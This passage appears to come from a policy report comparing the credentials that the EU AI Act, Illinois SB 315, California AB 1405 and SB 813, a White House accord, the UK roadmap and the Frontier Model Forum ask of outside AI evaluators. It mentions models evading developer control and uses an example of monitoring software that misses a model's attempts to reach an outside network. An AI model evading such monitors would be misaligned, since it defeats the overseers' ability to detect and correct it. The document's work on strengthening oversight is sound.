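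Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 even on independence, arguing that its conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. One checklist question is whether staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR apparently disclosed this, since his source is the disclosures section of its own report, but the checklist question didn't cover it.

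Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. A competitor's equity stake only has to be disclosed. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

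These gaps look fairly easy to fix. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could adopt a similar period. Disclosure would suit this field better than a four-year ban. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them, so a ban would improve independence but leave fewer skilled people to do the tests.

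Agreements with individual developers involve a similar trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that rotating evaluators who work inside a developer can reduce bias from familiarity and the risk that the developer captures them. But each rotation also replaces evaluators who know the developer's systems with newcomers who still have to learn them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, comes closer to asking for skill. It calls on developers to use several evaluation organisations, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", but includes no way to test that expertise, so a developer could still decide for itself who has enough.

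### Would credentials shut out small expert groups?

Every check described here takes time or money, which a large firm can spread over more work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditing is already concentrated in well-resourced settings, and that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects. A demanding credential could make both problems worse.

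Suppose three university virologists have found a way to get a model to solve laboratory problems that other evaluators thought it couldn't. They have no quality manual and no security certificate for their computers, and none of them wants to become a full-time evaluator. Rules like CHECK's would shut them out, because CHECK test teams may contain only people registered with the NCSC, and every team leader must be a permanent employee of the company. If a frontier scheme copied these rules, its evaluators could lose access to some of the people most likely to find a danger.

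Brundage and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which people without accreditation could take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis, while accredited auditors remained accountable for the work. Whole organisations might need accreditation only in some settings, such as government procurement. They also suggest extra training for academics, who often already have the technical skills and could benefit from the income.

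This answers much of the objection, but it leaves the accredited firm in charge of the conclusions. The virologists might show that the model can guide a novice through a difficult procedure, and a lead auditor with no background in biology could still reduce the finding to a footnote. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. Specialists in limited roles should have the same right within their own team. The scheme should also leave unaccredited groups free to publish their own tests of public models.

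Sensitive work justifies stricter rules. A small group that wants access to an unreleased model without safeguards should have to show that it can keep the model secure, however good its virologists are. That is a reason to check the group's security, or to let its members work on the developer's premises, but not to require a general credential in AI auditing.

Blind samples disadvantage small groups less than paperwork audits do, because three people who find a hidden capability have shown as much skill as a firm of three hundred that finds it. A small group would still need computing power and a few weeks of paid time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body to provide both accreditation and funding. If that body paid for candidates' first attempt at a blind sample, the virologists could take the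 same test as a large firm.

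## Which credentials do laws, governments and developers ask of evaluators?

Evaluators will pay for a credential mainly if it gets them work, which depends largely on what lawmakers, governments and developers ask for. By October 2026 several of them had written down what they expect of an outside assessor, but none of the provisions discussed here requires the assessor to hold a certificate or accreditation under ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 or ISO/IEC 17025.

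Most requirements from laws, governments and developers describe the necessary competence in a sentence or two and leave someone else, often the developer, to decide who has it. One way to check the wording is to consider a certification firm accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 work, with twenty qualified auditors who have never tested a model. The wording is too loose if it would allow this firm to take a job that the public would expect to include testing.

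### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act (2024), a "notified body" must assess some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, before they go on sale. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to make these assessments. Notified bodies have no role in checking general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can evaluate those models itself.

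Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and have staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI system. It must also know enough to judge any work it outsources. An applicant can submit either an accreditation certificate or other documents as evidence. Article 31 names no ISO standard. Under Article 32, however, a body that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has listed for this purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, so an ISO standard could become relevant later.

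Annex VII of the Act requires the notified body to examine the developer's quality management system, which is close to the imaginary certification firm's usual work. But the notified body must also examine the technical documentation and, if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, carry out adequate tests itself. The firm would struggle with this part because it would need new people and equipment. Annex VII is a good model for combining an audit with testing, although the tests concern the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, not whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

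Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and request access to the model. The experts need scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI companies, and the ability to work carefully and objectively. The first criterion would be hard for an auditor with a law degree to meet, but it doesn't require experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, so a researcher who makes models train faster would easily meet it. The criteria are general enough that the quality of an evaluation will depend on whom the Commission picks.

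The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has the most specific wording on evaluators' credentials. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test their models for each serious risk, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must have significant expertise in that risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential material.

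This rules out the certification firm, because auditing experience is not experience of evaluating models. The Code's examples of suitable backgrounds for people on an evaluation team include a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method for the risk, and three years of applied work in a relevant field, but not an ISO certificate.

Under the Code, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations do this work. The developer also makes the first judgement about who is qualified, so one that doesn't want outside evaluators could set an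 unduly high standard.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to undergo an outside audit. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether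 it has complied.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws require less than the Illinois act. They require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and calls this requirement a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate.

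The Illinois act on catastrophic AI risk requires independent audits of developers' compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit provisions don't mention running a test or getting access to a model.

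The audit therefore has the same limit as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. If a framework requires an outside test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place before release, but weak elicitation could still have made the score too low.

The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This excludes an accounting firm that has never worked with such a person. But the wording doesn't clearly require those experts to work on the audit itself, so if the certification firm had once hired a METR researcher for two days as a technical expert, it could argue that it qualifies.

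A strict regulator could argue that the team must be competent for the specific audit, and so must include technical experts if the framework depends on technical tests. Outsiders will have some basis for judging the team's competence, because the audit report must describe its methods and list everyone involved. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it, with any redactions the law allows.

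A bigger gap is that the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum competence for third-party evaluators. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must disclose how far they were involved with each new model. Illinois therefore sets stricter requirements for the people who audit the paperwork around a test than for the people who run the test.

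A defender of the act could call this a sensible division of labour. Legislators can't write a good rule about elicitation, and an annual audit makes it much harder for a company to quietly abandon its own safety procedures. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also valuable. An auditor may repeat some of the tests, though the act doesn't require it. But repeating tests is expensive, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who plans to repeat them may lose the job to a cheaper one.

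The provisions on the framework and its audit name no ISO standard. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A developer must also describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be useful evidence on that point, but it wouldn't replace the annual audit.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. One creates a register of AI auditors, and its text appears in *AB 1405* (2026), on a legislative database run by the news organisation CalMatters. The law defines a "covered AI audit" mostly in terms of process auditing, as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that state law requires.

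From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. An applicant must disclose:

- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- the standards it applies when auditing, with ISO and NIST given as examples of organisations that publish them
- the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

The last of these could be the most informative. An evaluator could list its validation studies, while the certification firm would have to explain the basis for its own claims. But the law requires no exam or accreditation, and the state doesn't have to verify an applicant's claims before issuing a registration number.

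The register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Auditors must also display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. Buyers could mistake the number for a licence, and those who see it in an advertisement may never read the notice on the register.

The law requires the people assigned to the audit to have, collectively, the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise that the subject needs. ISO/IEC 42006 also lets a team share its technical knowledge, and in both cases the auditor is the first to decide what knowledge is necessary. A certification firm could reasonably say that its staff have enough expertise to check whether a developer followed its own testing policy, but they don't have enough to judge whether the tests were any good.

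The law treats licensed accountants differently. It deems them to meet its independence and competence requirements if they follow their own professional rules, such as the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code also requires competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about AI should decline the work. But when the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which would then have to judge work such as an audit of biosecurity controls.

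Whether an evaluator needs to register may depend on the test. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen probably isn't a covered AI audit, because it measures the model rather than a control. A test of whether a filter blocks dangerous biology questions might be one if state law requires the filter. An evaluator could need a registration number for only part of a project. The state can adopt regulations, and it would help if they settled this.

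The law is stricter on conflicts of interest than AEF-1, the industry standard on evaluators' working conditions. It bars anyone conducting a covered audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit. Bak-Coleman complained that an evaluator was discussing a job with the developer, which would breach this rule if the work counted as a covered audit.

A certifier that combines this work with ISO/IEC 42001 certification faces a conflict, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to recommend specific solutions to its certification clients. The California report must describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, and the Illinois report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's processes. Both laws seem to allow the certifier to leave the recommendations out, but it is safer for different firms to do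 the two jobs.

### Verification organisations under SB 813

The second California law comes closer to requiring testing skill. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page with the full text, the state will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for choosing them.

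The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, can identify suitable metrics and methods, and employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". It must also consider independence and conflicts of interest. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use. The grounds the agency must consider for suspending an organisation include serious doubts about its competence.

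How demanding the requirement is depends largely on how the agency defines "sufficient". The agency could require applicants to find a hidden capability in a sample model, or to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for the tests they sell. It could also accept just a list of CVs and a page about methodology. The law permits any of these and names none of the ISO standards.

Two provisions could lead the agency to favour management-system credentials. Where practicable, it has to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, and let organisations reuse audits prepared for similar requirements if these satisfy the new ones. The certification firm would present its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation as proof of competence. The agency could reasonably accept this as evidence of impartiality and good record-keeping, but should not accept it as evidence of technical expertise in testing.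 It has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, some of whom should understand this distinction.

The definitions in SB 813 also create a problem for bodies that only test models. A verification organisation is by definition an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts covered audits, which are audits of controls and processes. METR might not qualify. Under another clause, however, an organisation doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register, which suggests that legislators wanted evaluators to be able to register. The agency will have to reconcile the two clauses.

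Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced that his bill establishes "independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence", which most readers would take to mean that outsiders will test models. His office also described the framework as voluntary, and the bill does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit.

Developers may still want an audit, because the law makes one relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm that an AI system caused. But if the agency designates both the certification firm and a skilled evaluator, a developer worried about lawsuits might choose whichever is less likely to find a problem. A court could correct for this by examining what the assessor did.

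According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems at two levels. The minimum level covered compliance with California law, and the advanced level covered systems that substantially exceed its requirements. The enacted law omits the commission and the two levels, and concentrates on who may be a verification organisation.

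### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies commit to four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
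- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside assessor that checks them independently
- a committee of the company's board that oversees the whole arrangement

Under the third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to examine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The clause requires the evaluator to be independent but sets no competence requirement and names no standard.

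The word "or" matters here because an auditor and an evaluator would check the same safeguard differently. Suppose a company has software that should raise an alarm when a model tries to reach a computer outside its test environment. An auditor could confirm that the software is switched on, that staff review the alarms within a day, and that someone followed up on the last ten. An evaluator could set up a safe imitation of the outside network, have a model try to reach it 100 times, and count the alarms. Both would have assessed whether detection was operating as intended, but if the software missed 40 attempts, only the evaluator would be likely to find out.

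The certification firm could therefore serve as the external auditor without testing anything, and a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could try to present its existing certifier in that role. The company would need to check that the certificate covers the right teams. The accord doesn't say that a management-system audit is enough, but the clause doesn't rule it out.

News coverage has already blurred the distinction between management-system certification and technical testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four-part system as including "independent testing of AI safeguards", and presents the outside assessor as a response to concerns that companies test their own models. It correctly notes that the accord specifies no single testing method and establishes no common government-appointed auditor. According to The Western Journal, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said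 the layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. That confidence is justified only if some of the assessors examine the technology itself.

The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and the accord states that its steps might later become law. Either the meetings or the legislation would be a good opportunity to replace "auditor or evaluator" with "auditor and evaluator", and to specify what each must be able to do.

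### Britain's choice between people, methods and firms

The UK government has discussed which kind of credential to use more openly than most governments. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how to improve a market of more than 524 companies whose quality, it says, is unclear, but it creates no duty for developers. Certifications for AI assurance already exist, but the roadmap says their quality is hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS issues them. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

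The government considered three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What someone would check | Main reasons for | Main reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person's skills and knowledge | Firms could show that they employ qualified people | Needs training courses and an agreed scope, neither of which is ready |
| Certify processes | A particular method, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Services would be more consistent, and foreign buyers might recognise them | Slow and expensive, and could imply agreement on best practice that doesn't exist |
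| Accredit firms | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Would cover the whole organisation | The market is too new and varied for general requirements |

"Process" here refers to an evaluator's performance test, whereas in management-system auditing it refers to the way an organisation is run. Certifying the test would be closer to ISO/IEC 17025 than to ISO/IEC 42001.

The objections to certifying processes apply strongly to dangerous capability tests. The roadmap notes that approval under Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average. A method for testing frontier models could be out of date before it was certified. The roadmap also notes that certificates are static, which makes it harder for a firm to change its method as practice improves.

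The objection to accrediting firms is less convincing for evaluators, because an evaluator can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 for a single named test, however varied the wider market is.

The government chose to start with people because it said neither of the other options was mature enough to deliver its full benefits. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. (DSIT is the government's technology department, and techUK is a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group.) In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different assurance jobs need, and map the information assessors need from their clients.

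A professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditing because it is the most mature part of the market. This is practical, but people could easily mistake the title "certified AI auditor" for evidence of testing skill, as they do other credentials. The roadmap gives AI and machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards as examples of relevant knowledge. A scheme based mainly on these would produce people much like the imaginary firm's auditors.

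UK AISI has the relevant experience and is part of the wider programme, but techUK places it in the work on innovation and measurement, while BCS leads on professional qualifications. The consortium could prevent much of the confusion by asking UK AISI to help define a separate set of skills for people who test models, and by giving the testers' eventual certificate a different name.

UKAS says its accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers plays a "vital role" in implementing the roadmap. Accredited certification does fit the government's aim of a more trustworthy market, but the government's stated priority is a profession with its own skills framework. UKAS's wording could mislead readers into thinking the government has chosen management-system certification as its mark of a good AI assessor.

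### What developers say they look for

Developers have described testing skill in more detail than any of these governments except the EU. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes practices that its member companies use or have considered. It divides assessments by purpose, which can be to confirm what the developer did, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

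| Type of assessment | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats the developer's most important tests | Technical knowledge of AI, expertise in the risk, and statistical care |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they claim to | Deep knowledge of both evaluation and the risk |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion | Expertise in the risk and experience with structured safety arguments |
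| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods | Strong elicitation skills, expertise in the risk, and experience of threat modelling |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the model's safeguards | Experience of red-teaming and specialised knowledge, such as alternative notations for chemicals |

The two reviews are the rows most relevant to the certification firm, because neither requires running a test. A holistic review is much like an audit, since the assessor reads documents and checks whether the evidence supports the claims. But the Frontier Model Forum expects reviewers to know the particular risk area, such as biosecurity. It also wants them to catch errors such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which a developer would do if it relied on too few failed attempts.

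The report therefore describes roles that the certification firm couldn't fill with its present staff, and the firm's ISO credentials wouldn't help much. The Frontier Model Forum names no ISO standard as a qualification. It says that the field still has to develop accreditation frameworks for assessors, and that people who combine elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a risk remain scarce. It also expects assessors to show, before they receive sensitive information, that they can protect it. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could help show this.

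These are descriptions of practice, not commitments. The report says that members often differ in their aims and approaches. Developers decide when to bring in an assessor, how deep the work should go and how much access to give, which the report says should be the minimum necessary. A company could agree with what the report says about elicitation skills and still hire an assessor who lacks them, and no outsider would be in a position to object.

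The report also allows the developer's own employees to take part in some open-ended assessments, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. These employees may be excellent testers and would know the model well, but in ISO's terms their work is first-party. A developer that counted it towards "third-party assessment" would mislead readers about the testers' independence, though not about their skill.

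### How the requirements compare

The last column gives the likely answer for a firm that is qualified only to audit management systems.

| Text | Testing, process audit or both? | Competence required | ISO standard named for assessors | Could the firm do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Both, with the body's own tests if the developer's are inadequate | Staff with experience of the relevant AI systems | None, though a harmonised standard can give a presumption of compliance | No |
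| EU AI Act, experts appointed by the Commission | Evaluation of the model | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | None | Very unlikely |
| EU Code of Practice, external evaluators | Testing | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process audit | Competence for the audit, including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts | None in the audit provisions | Possibly, if it has hired such experts |
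| California AB 1405 | Mainly process audit | The team's collective skills, or accountancy rules for licensed accountants | None, though ISO appears as a publisher of standards | Yes, for many audits |
| California SB 813 | Not settled | Ability to assess AI risks, and "sufficient technical expertise" | None | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
| White House accord | Either | Independence only | None in the clause on outside assessors | Yes |
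| UK roadmap | No duty to do either | Skills framework still in preparation | None required | No duty to fulfil |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Both testing and expert review | Expertise in the risk, rigour and security, with elicitation skills for open-ended tests | None | No |
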